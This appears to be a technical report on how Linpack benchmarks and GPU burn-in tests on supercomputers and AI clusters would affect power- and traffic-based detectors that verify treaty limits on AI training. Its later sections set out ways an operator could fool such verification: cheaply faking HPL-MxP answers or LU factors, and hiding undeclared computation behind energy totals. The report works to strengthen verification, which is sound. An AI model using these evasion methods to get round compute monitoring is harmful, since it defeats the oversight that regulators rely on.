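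The team must have made other large runs too. After the program stalled at large scale, Goto and colleagues changed how it combines data within a panel, and they saw in later runs that the new version was less sensitive to delays. But they had the machine only for limited periods, so they generally couldn't test one setting at a time. No count of trial runs appears to be public for Aurora or for the leading machines at Oak Ridge, Livermore, Jülich and RIKEN.

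Hardware faults can add failed attempts, because standard HPL saves no intermediate results and has to start again from the beginning. Suppose failures strike at random, on average once every m hours, and the operator restarts a run of T hours immediately each time. The average machine time needed to complete one run is then

machine time = m × (e^(T/m) − 1)

*Healthy by design* (Akesson and Volta, 2026), which describes how the AI cloud company Crusoe tests its servers, cites an average of 1.8 hours between failures on 16,384 GPUs. On that many of the 80 GB chips from the earlier example, an HPL-MxP run would last 24 minutes, or an average of 27 minutes including restarts after failures, so failures would hardly matter. On 100,000 chips, failures would come about every 18 minutes, and the one-hour run would need about 30 attempts and 8.5 hours of machine time.

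Aurora's record suggests that this failure rate is too pessimistic for a well-prepared benchmark. Its HPL run used about 55,000 GPUs for 4.4 hours, and at the rate Akesson and Volta cite, only one such attempt in several thousand would have succeeded. The figures for AI clusters may include failures that would not affect Linpack, such as problems with storage or training software. Aurora's team also checked for weak nodes and unstable links before large jobs.

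### Acceptance tests

Before accepting a new cluster, the buyer checks that it performs as promised, starting with small tests. In AMD's acceptance guide for its Instinct accelerators, the operator validates one server completely and copies its configuration to the others before testing the network and the cluster as a whole. The single-server benchmarks include one for rocBLAS, AMD's library for matrix arithmetic, so a matrix multiplication (GEMM) test can replace Linpack at this stage.

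Linpack is still a common choice for testing clusters. *Testing and Validation*, a guide from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, recommends HPL-MxP and tests of Nvidia's communication library as the first tools for checking GPU performance against similar systems. It allows only minutes for a quick HPL check. OpenFlightHPC's *HPL Benchmark Example* notes that running HPL on several nodes can also reveal network faults. This gives operators a reason to run it across a whole cluster even if they aren't interested in the rankings.

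The contract can make a benchmark score a condition of acceptance. At RWTH Aachen University in Germany, each node of one cluster had to exceed 1.72 × 10¹² operations per second on HPL and reach a set memory speed. According to HPC Wiki's *Regression Testing (Admin Guide)*, Aachen applies the same thresholds whenever the vendor returns a repaired node. Staff run HPL and a memory benchmark on it in a loop for several hours, and send it back if the average is too low or if it crashes or overheats.

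A burn-in, meant to make weak parts fail before the cluster goes into service, can take days. RDP, an Indian hardware supplier, recommends the following schedule.

| Phase | Length | Load |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 2–4 hours | Nvidia diagnostics, a short HPL run and communication tests within each server |
| Heat test | 24–48 hours | HPL in a loop on all servers at once, near the chips' power limit |
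| Network test | 24 hours | Communication tests across the full cluster, plus storage traffic |
| Realistic work | 24–48 hours | A training job that saves checkpoints |

This is a supplier's advice, and operators may do much less. In the heat test, each server probably runs its own copy of HPL, since the network is tested separately afterwards. On a server with eight of the example's 80 GB chips, HPL would finish in about 36 seconds, so a 48-hour loop would contain about 4,800 runs. The servers would soon stop running in sync, and their drops in power would mostly average out across the building. A power meter would record a nearly level load for one or two days, far longer than the 12-hour cutoff suggested earlier for a single Linpack run.

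The last phase is training, even if nobody wants the resulting model. According to Akesson and Volta, Crusoe also runs training software on many servers at once before it hands a new cluster to a customer. Labelling such a test as training would correctly describe the computation, so it would not be a false positive.

### Routine tests on AI clusters

The public lists cover only a small part of the world's AI hardware. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI chips provide as much computing power as more than 15 million H100s. If 15 million actual H100s each ran HPL at 36 to 45 trillion operations per second, their total would be about 30 times the combined score of all 500 systems on the November 2026 list. This comparison is rough because many newer AI chips are weaker in 64-bit arithmetic than their AI performance suggests.

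Some AI clusters appear on the list. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with H100s, ranks seventh, and CHIE-4 was 21st in June 2026. But a company that rents out its chips or trains its own models gains little from a ranking based on 64-bit arithmetic, and a full-machine run would interrupt the cluster's paying work.

Companies do need to find faulty chips, however. At the start of every hour, software at CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, starts a 20-to-30-minute test on servers where no customer is using a GPU. CoreWeave's *HPC Verification* describes running all of a GPU's processor cores at full load for about 20 minutes, as well as benchmarking common deep-learning operations in 8-bit and 16-bit formats. Some tests use a single server and others use a group. Customers can't turn the tests off, but a test normally stops as soon as a customer's job needs the server.

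CoreWeave does not mention Linpack. Its deep-learning benchmarks probably consist largely of GEMM, so they should look more like the GEMM loops that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded than like a full HPL-MxP run. The company leaves these tests out of its usage reports, so an auditor who compared those reports with power readings would find heavy computation that no customer had ordered.

Since the tests start on the hour, many servers can begin at once. If 1 to 10% of the servers in a 100,000-GPU cluster were idle at the start of an hour, 1,000 to 10,000 GPUs would go to full load together. These idle shares are assumptions, but at 10% the load would be the size of a substantial training run for about 20 minutes, even if each server ran its test independently.

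Crusoe tests each server before it enters service and repeats some of the tests after upgrades and repairs. Akesson and Volta list HPL among the tests for servers with AMD chips, whose score must match the expected value for that type of server. Servers with Nvidia chips run Nvidia's own diagnostics instead. They also undergo a test that raises and lowers the load 20 times to expose weak power supplies. Depending on how fast the load changes, this test could resemble the rhythm of training steps more than Linpack does, but it would end after 20 cycles.

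Operators can also use simpler tools. AWS Labs' *GPU Stress Testing* includes gpu_burn, which multiplies matrices repeatedly for as long as the operator specifies (60 seconds in one example). A short test like this is enough to check one server's cooling but provides little information about the network.

Tests after faults add to the total. Akesson and Volta cite failure rates ranging from one every 47 days on eight GPUs to one every 1.8 hours on 16,384. Scaled to 100,000 GPUs, these rates amount to between about 80 and 270 failures per day. If each failure led to a test of one server, and each test took the 35 minutes that CoreWeave allows for a test on request, the average server would spend one to five hours a year being tested. Many failures are caused by software and may not lead to a test.

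### An estimate of hours per year

This estimate separates Linpack runs on a full machine from tests on individual servers, because only a full-machine run has the network traffic and the long decline described in earlier sections. It uses a supercomputer the size of Aurora and an AI cluster of 100,000 H100s. All results are calculated from the assumptions below.

The low estimate for the supercomputer's first year of benchmarking is 14 hours, the calculated run time for Aurora's four published results, which fell within about a year. The high estimate assumes ten full-length attempts for each result. For a later year, the low estimate is zero, because the operator may run neither benchmark. The high estimate is 30 hours, which assumes one HPL run and one HPL-MxP run after each of four maintenance periods.

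An AI cluster may never run Linpack as a single machine. The high figure for its first year is 21 hours, which is enough to complete one run of each benchmark at the failure rate that Akesson and Volta cite. For first-year tests on individual servers, both rows use RDP's schedule. The low figure includes only the shortest first check, and the high figure adds the longest heat test.

For later years, the estimate assumes that the AI cluster follows CoreWeave's hourly schedule and that its servers are idle 1 to 10% of the time. Each server would then run between 29 hours of tests a year (1% idle, with 20 minutes of tests per idle hour) and 438 hours (10% idle, with 30 minutes per idle hour). The figures in the table also include tests after failures and are rounded.

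| Cluster and period | Linpack on the full machine (hours per year) | Tests on individual servers (hours per server per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, first year | 14–140 | 2–52 |
| Supercomputer, later year | 0–30 | Several after each repair; number of repairs unknown |
| AI cluster, first year | 0–21 | 2–52, before hourly tests begin |
| AI cluster, later year | Probably 0 | 30–440 |

Even the highest figure for full-machine runs, 140 hours, is less than 2% of a year. Runs for the lists should mostly take place in the months before June and November, although the timing of acceptance tests depends on when the hardware arrives.

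The number of trial runs is the main unknown for the supercomputer. Ten attempts per result is a guess, and an operator with an unstable new machine might need more. The range for the AI cluster depends mostly on how often its servers are idle. CoreWeave stops a test when a customer needs the server, so short idle periods would also lead to fewer hours of testing than the calculation assumes.

It is also unclear how typical CoreWeave is. According to 翁, five large US cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If these companies test their servers only after installation and repair, most AI clusters would run such tests for a few hours per server each year, well below the table's range for later years.

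## How many false alarms would follow, and can a claimed benchmark run be checked?

On a supercomputer that runs Linpack for 40 hours a year, a training detector might raise no false alarms, or one for every run. The range is wide because nobody has measured a detector's error rate on Linpack. An operator can usually explain such an alarm by giving the benchmark's settings. A verifier can then compare those settings with the readings, ask for a repeat run and check the answer. For HPL-MxP, a correct answer is weaker evidence of a real run than it seems, because there are much quicker ways to find it. The alarm counts below are calculated from stated assumptions.

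### From flagged windows to alarms

Forty hours of Linpack runs is 0.46% of a year and lies within the earlier estimate for a supercomputer's first year. A detector that judges five minutes of readings at a time would split those hours into 480 windows. The detection studies provide three error rates to try. Kimpson's training classifier flagged no non-AI work, Rahman and Tajdari's flagged about 3% of everything that was not training, and the classifiers of Kimpson and colleagues flagged at least 97% of simulated loads with a training-like rhythm.

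A verifier investigates whole runs, so the number of runs with at least one flagged window matters more than the number of flagged windows. The table divides the 40 hours in two ways and assumes that errors occur at random across windows.

| Error rate per window | Flagged windows | Flagged runs, if ten runs last four hours each | Flagged runs, if 40 runs last one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
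| 3% | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 97% | 466 | 10 | 40 |

The verifier can reduce the false alarms in the middle row by waiting for several flagged windows. Under Kimpson's rule of three flagged windows in five, if 3% of windows were wrongly flagged at random, a four-hour run would have at most a 1.1% chance of causing an alarm, or about one alarm in nine years of benchmarking. If 97% were wrongly flagged, every run would still cause an alarm.

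Real errors are unlikely to be random, because every Linpack run goes through the same phases. A detector that mistook only the last seven minutes of each four-hour run for training would also have an error rate of 3%, but it would flag all ten runs. If the misclassified phase lasted 20 minutes, the three-of-five rule would not help either.

The first row is uncertain too, because the upper limit from Kimpson's short test would allow 128 alarms in 40 hours.

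Even the worst case may need few investigations, because operators tend to run benchmarks in campaigns, for example after maintenance. Ten flagged runs might belong to four campaigns and need only four explanations. Baker and colleagues note that arms control studies recommend a permanent consultative commission, where experts from both sides can settle such questions early.

### Why an average says little about a rare workload

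A year contains 105,120 five-minute windows. Suppose a verifier sets the alarm threshold using readings from a year in which the facility did no AI training, and accepts false alarms in 1% of windows. That allows 1,051 false alarms. Only 480 of the year's windows contain Linpack, so the detector could flag all of them and still meet the 1% target.

Small test sets also can't show that errors are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's data include 65 runs of scientific programs. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on them, the true error rate for such programs could be as high as 4.5%, at 95% confidence. If only five of the runs came from one program, the upper limit for that program would be 45%.

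A researcher would need 99 runs without a mistake to show that the error rate on Linpack is below 3%. That would take about 45 minutes on a single H200, based on the earlier calculation of 27 seconds for one HPL-MxP factorization. The runs should vary in matrix size and panel width, because repeating the same run 99 times would show little more than doing it once. Testing full-machine runs this way would take far more time than any operator is likely to give up.

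### Waiting a day before raising an alarm

Kimpson and colleagues also tested a way to combine the scores of all the windows in a day. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows from a facility whose main workload is inference. If p is the share of windows that scored at least as high, counting the new one, the window contributes a factor of 1/(2√p). The test multiplies these factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms.

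This test would not prevent false alarms from a benchmark with a clear training-like rhythm. A window that outscores all 5,000 others contributes a factor of about 35, so two such windows at the start of the day are enough to trigger an alarm. Ordinary windows usually contribute factors below one, so after 12 ordinary hours an alarm would take about ten high-scoring windows, which a Linpack run could supply in 50 minutes.

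A stricter rule would raise an alarm only after the training-like signal has lasted 24 hours. Like the 12-hour cutoff considered earlier, this would exclude single Linpack runs but still flag training runs that last weeks.

The longer wait would also miss more short training runs. At 400 × 10¹² operations per second per chip, the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 29,000 chips can train to 10²⁴ operations in a day. A larger cluster would pass that number, which is the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, before the alarm went off. The wait is less of a problem for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, which would take 290,000 chips to reach in a day.

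The rule also has to tolerate interruptions. Akesson and Volta cite an average of one failure every 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs, and at that rate the chance of an unbroken day of training is about one in 600,000. But a verifier who ignores short gaps also counts separate benchmark runs as one. The next table shows the effect on the example cluster of 100,000 chips, assuming the detector labels every job as training and the looped benchmark pauses for ten minutes between runs.

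| Job | Total length | Alarm if the signal must be unbroken | Alarm if gaps of up to 30 minutes are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HPL-MxP run | 1 hour | No | No |
| Ten HPL-MxP runs | 11.5 hours | No | No |
| Burn-in with HPL-MxP in a loop | 48 hours | No | Yes |
| Training to 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | No | No |
| Training to 10²⁵ operations | About 3 days | No, because of failures | Yes |

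The restarts can help the verifier separate the burn-in from training. Runs with the same settings take nearly the same time, so the gaps would come every 70 minutes. Random failures are much less regular, and the intervals between them vary by about as much as their average length. After each gap, Linpack also returns to its slowest cadence and lowest traffic rate, then speeds up, while training should resume at its usual pace. A 48-hour burn-in would repeat this pattern about 41 times.

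If each server runs its own copy of the benchmark, a meter on the whole building would not show the restarts and would show little shared rhythm. With 12,500 servers out of step, the combined rhythm is about 110 times weaker than if they ran together. A detector that looks for a rhythm would probably not flag the benchmark, but one that looks only for a day of high power would raise a false alarm.

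### Predicting what the run should look like

An operator who attributes an alarm to Linpack can state the matrix size n, the panel width NB, the process grid, the number format and the number of chips. These settings are enough to predict several readings. The values below are for the example HPL-MxP run with 60 million unknowns, panels of 4,096 columns and a 316 by 316 grid. C is the number of chips, R is the speed of each chip and b is the number of bytes sent per matrix entry.

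| Reading | Formula | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | n / NB | About 14,650 |
| Length of the factorization | ⅔n³ / (CR) | 1 hour |
| Starting cadence | CR / (2 × NB × n²) | 1.36 Hz |
| Data received by each chip | b × n² / √C, for a square grid | 22.8 terabytes |

The verifier may not know how fast the chips ran, but can still multiply the step rate at the start of the run by the run time. If the speed was constant, the result should be n / (3 × NB), or about 4,880 here, whatever that speed was. Counting the steps is a better check, because the total stays the same even if the speed changes during the run. Both checks need a meter or network counter that can distinguish individual steps.

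A verifier can rule out some false claims of a benchmark run by checking whether the matrix would have fit in memory. If a three-hour job on this cluster had been an HPL-MxP run at the same speed, its matrix would have had 87 million columns and taken up 15 petabytes at 2 bytes per entry, but the accelerators hold only 8 petabytes. The operator would have to claim that the rest was in the servers' ordinary memory, and the verifier could check that claim against the hardware and the benchmark's settings.

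The declared run should also account for the time the chips were busy. In one form of what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, the verifier divides the declared operations by the speed that an efficient program should reach. At 400 × 10¹² operations per second, the example run accounts for 100,000 chip-hours. If the verifier assumed 500 × 10¹², the run would account for only 80,000, and an honest operator would seem to be hiding 20,000 chip-hours of work. Baker and colleagues warn about this kind of false alarm. Published scores for similar machines make it easier to choose a realistic speed for Linpack than for most AI work.

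### Repeating the run

Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier re-run random parts of a declared workload and compare the results. For a physics simulation, the verifier could start from one saved state and check that the program reaches the next. Standard HPL saves no such states, so the simplest equivalent is to repeat the whole benchmark with the same settings while the verifier records power and traffic. This would take an hour on the example cluster.

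Two of their options for non-AI work on AI chips fit benchmarks well, although the options do not mention them. The verifier could classify the program from its code or from how it moves data. For work that isn't sensitive, it could also use methods that reveal everything. Linpack has no private data, although a vendor may want to keep its optimized code secret.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise expect re-running, code review and external measurements to help separate AI from non-AI work. They also proposed the kind of check against declared work that Kimpson later tested. In their version, an inspector would review the code once while recording the chips' power draw and network activity. Later runs would only need to match those readings, and the inspector would review the code again if the readings changed. For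 Linpack, a change in matrix size, panel width or software might require a new recording.

Repeating the benchmark on a few servers can partly check a claimed run. With the same panel width and share of memory filled, the repeat should start at nearly the same cadence as the full run, because the starting cadence does not depend on the number of chips. It would predict the full run's length less reliably, since the earlier comparison of large and small machines found differences of up to a quarter.

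### Checking the answer

The verifier can also check the solution. It needs the settings and the list of unknowns, which takes up 480 MB for the example run. It can regenerate the matrix, multiply it by the solution and compare the result with b. This takes about 2n² operations, or 7.2 × 10¹⁵, which is 20 million times fewer than the factorization needs. At 10¹² operations per second, well below the speed of one accelerator, the arithmetic would take two hours.

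A correct answer does not show when the operator computed it, or how often. Baker and colleagues describe operators who inflate their declared computation by claiming to have run the same job more times than they did. This would be easy with Linpack, because two runs on the same matrix have the same solution. Baker and colleagues also suggest making a program's results depend on a value that the verifier supplies. For Linpack, the verifier could supply a new starting number for the matrix generator for each run, so that nobody could compute the answer in advance.

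The check resembles the proof-of-work schemes that Scher and Thiergart suggest for verifying cryptocurrency mining. A miner tries different versions of a message until a scrambling function called a hash produces a result with enough leading zeros. This normally takes many attempts, but anyone can confirm the result by computing the hash once. Scher and Thiergart hope that similar methods could one day verify other kinds of work.

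HPL-MxP does not meet the second condition, because its answer can be easy to find. If the matrix has the large diagonal of the 2024 rules, and its other entries and b are random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, each diagonal entry in the example is about 15 million. Dividing each number in b by its diagonal entry then gives a good approximation of the answer. By calculation, this approximation would score about 4 on the benchmark's error test after one correction, and any score below 16 passes. Solving the system this way would take about 2n² operations, no more than checking the answer.

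Dongarra and Luszczek recommend a weaker diagonal partly to prevent this. But GMRES can still reach a correct answer without LU factors, although it needed 700 or more iterations in their tests, enough to make the run invalid. Seven hundred iterations take about 1,400n² operations, or 0.0035% of the factorization in the example. Even at one second per iteration, they would take about 12 minutes, leaving 48 minutes of the claimed hour for other work. A matrix of this size could need more iterations.

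Plain HPL is harder to shortcut because its random matrix has no strengthened diagonal, so simple iterative methods would normally converge far too slowly. An operator might still save time by factorizing the matrix in low precision and then refining the answer, if the low-precision factors were accurate enough.

Power readings alone cannot show that the factorization ran. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared computation could hide behind a given energy total. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A verifier has to allow for the most expensive honest version of the declared work, so an operator who runs a cheaper version can spend the difference on something else:

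hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + spare overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Based on measurements on Nvidia A100s, hidden work could in the worst case reach 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. Re-running the declared work, along with other restrictions, reduced it to 5.9%. For 100,000 A100s over one hour, this lowers the worst case from 1.3 × 10²³ hidden operations to 6.6 × 10²¹. But the calculation assumes that the declared work really ran, and a quick solution to HPL-MxP leaves that in doubt.

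Asking for intermediate results is a better test, and Baker and colleagues suggest it for AI models whose outputs an operator could predict without running them. In Linpack, the intermediate results are the factors L and U, which stay in memory after the factorization. Each entry of the original matrix should equal a row of L multiplied by a column of U, apart from rounding. After the run, the verifier could choose a few blocks of the matrix at random and check them. Checking a block of 4,096 by 4,096 entries halfway down the diagonal would take about 10¹⁵ operations, less than three seconds on one of the example's chips, and require about 490 GB of the factors.

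This test needs the weaker diagonal that Dongarra and Luszczek recommend. With the 2024 matrix, an operator could skip the factorization, use the entries on and above the diagonal as U, and divide the entries below it by the diagonal entries to get L. In the example, the resulting errors would typically be smaller than the rounding errors of 16-bit numbers, so the verifier could not tell these factors from real ones.
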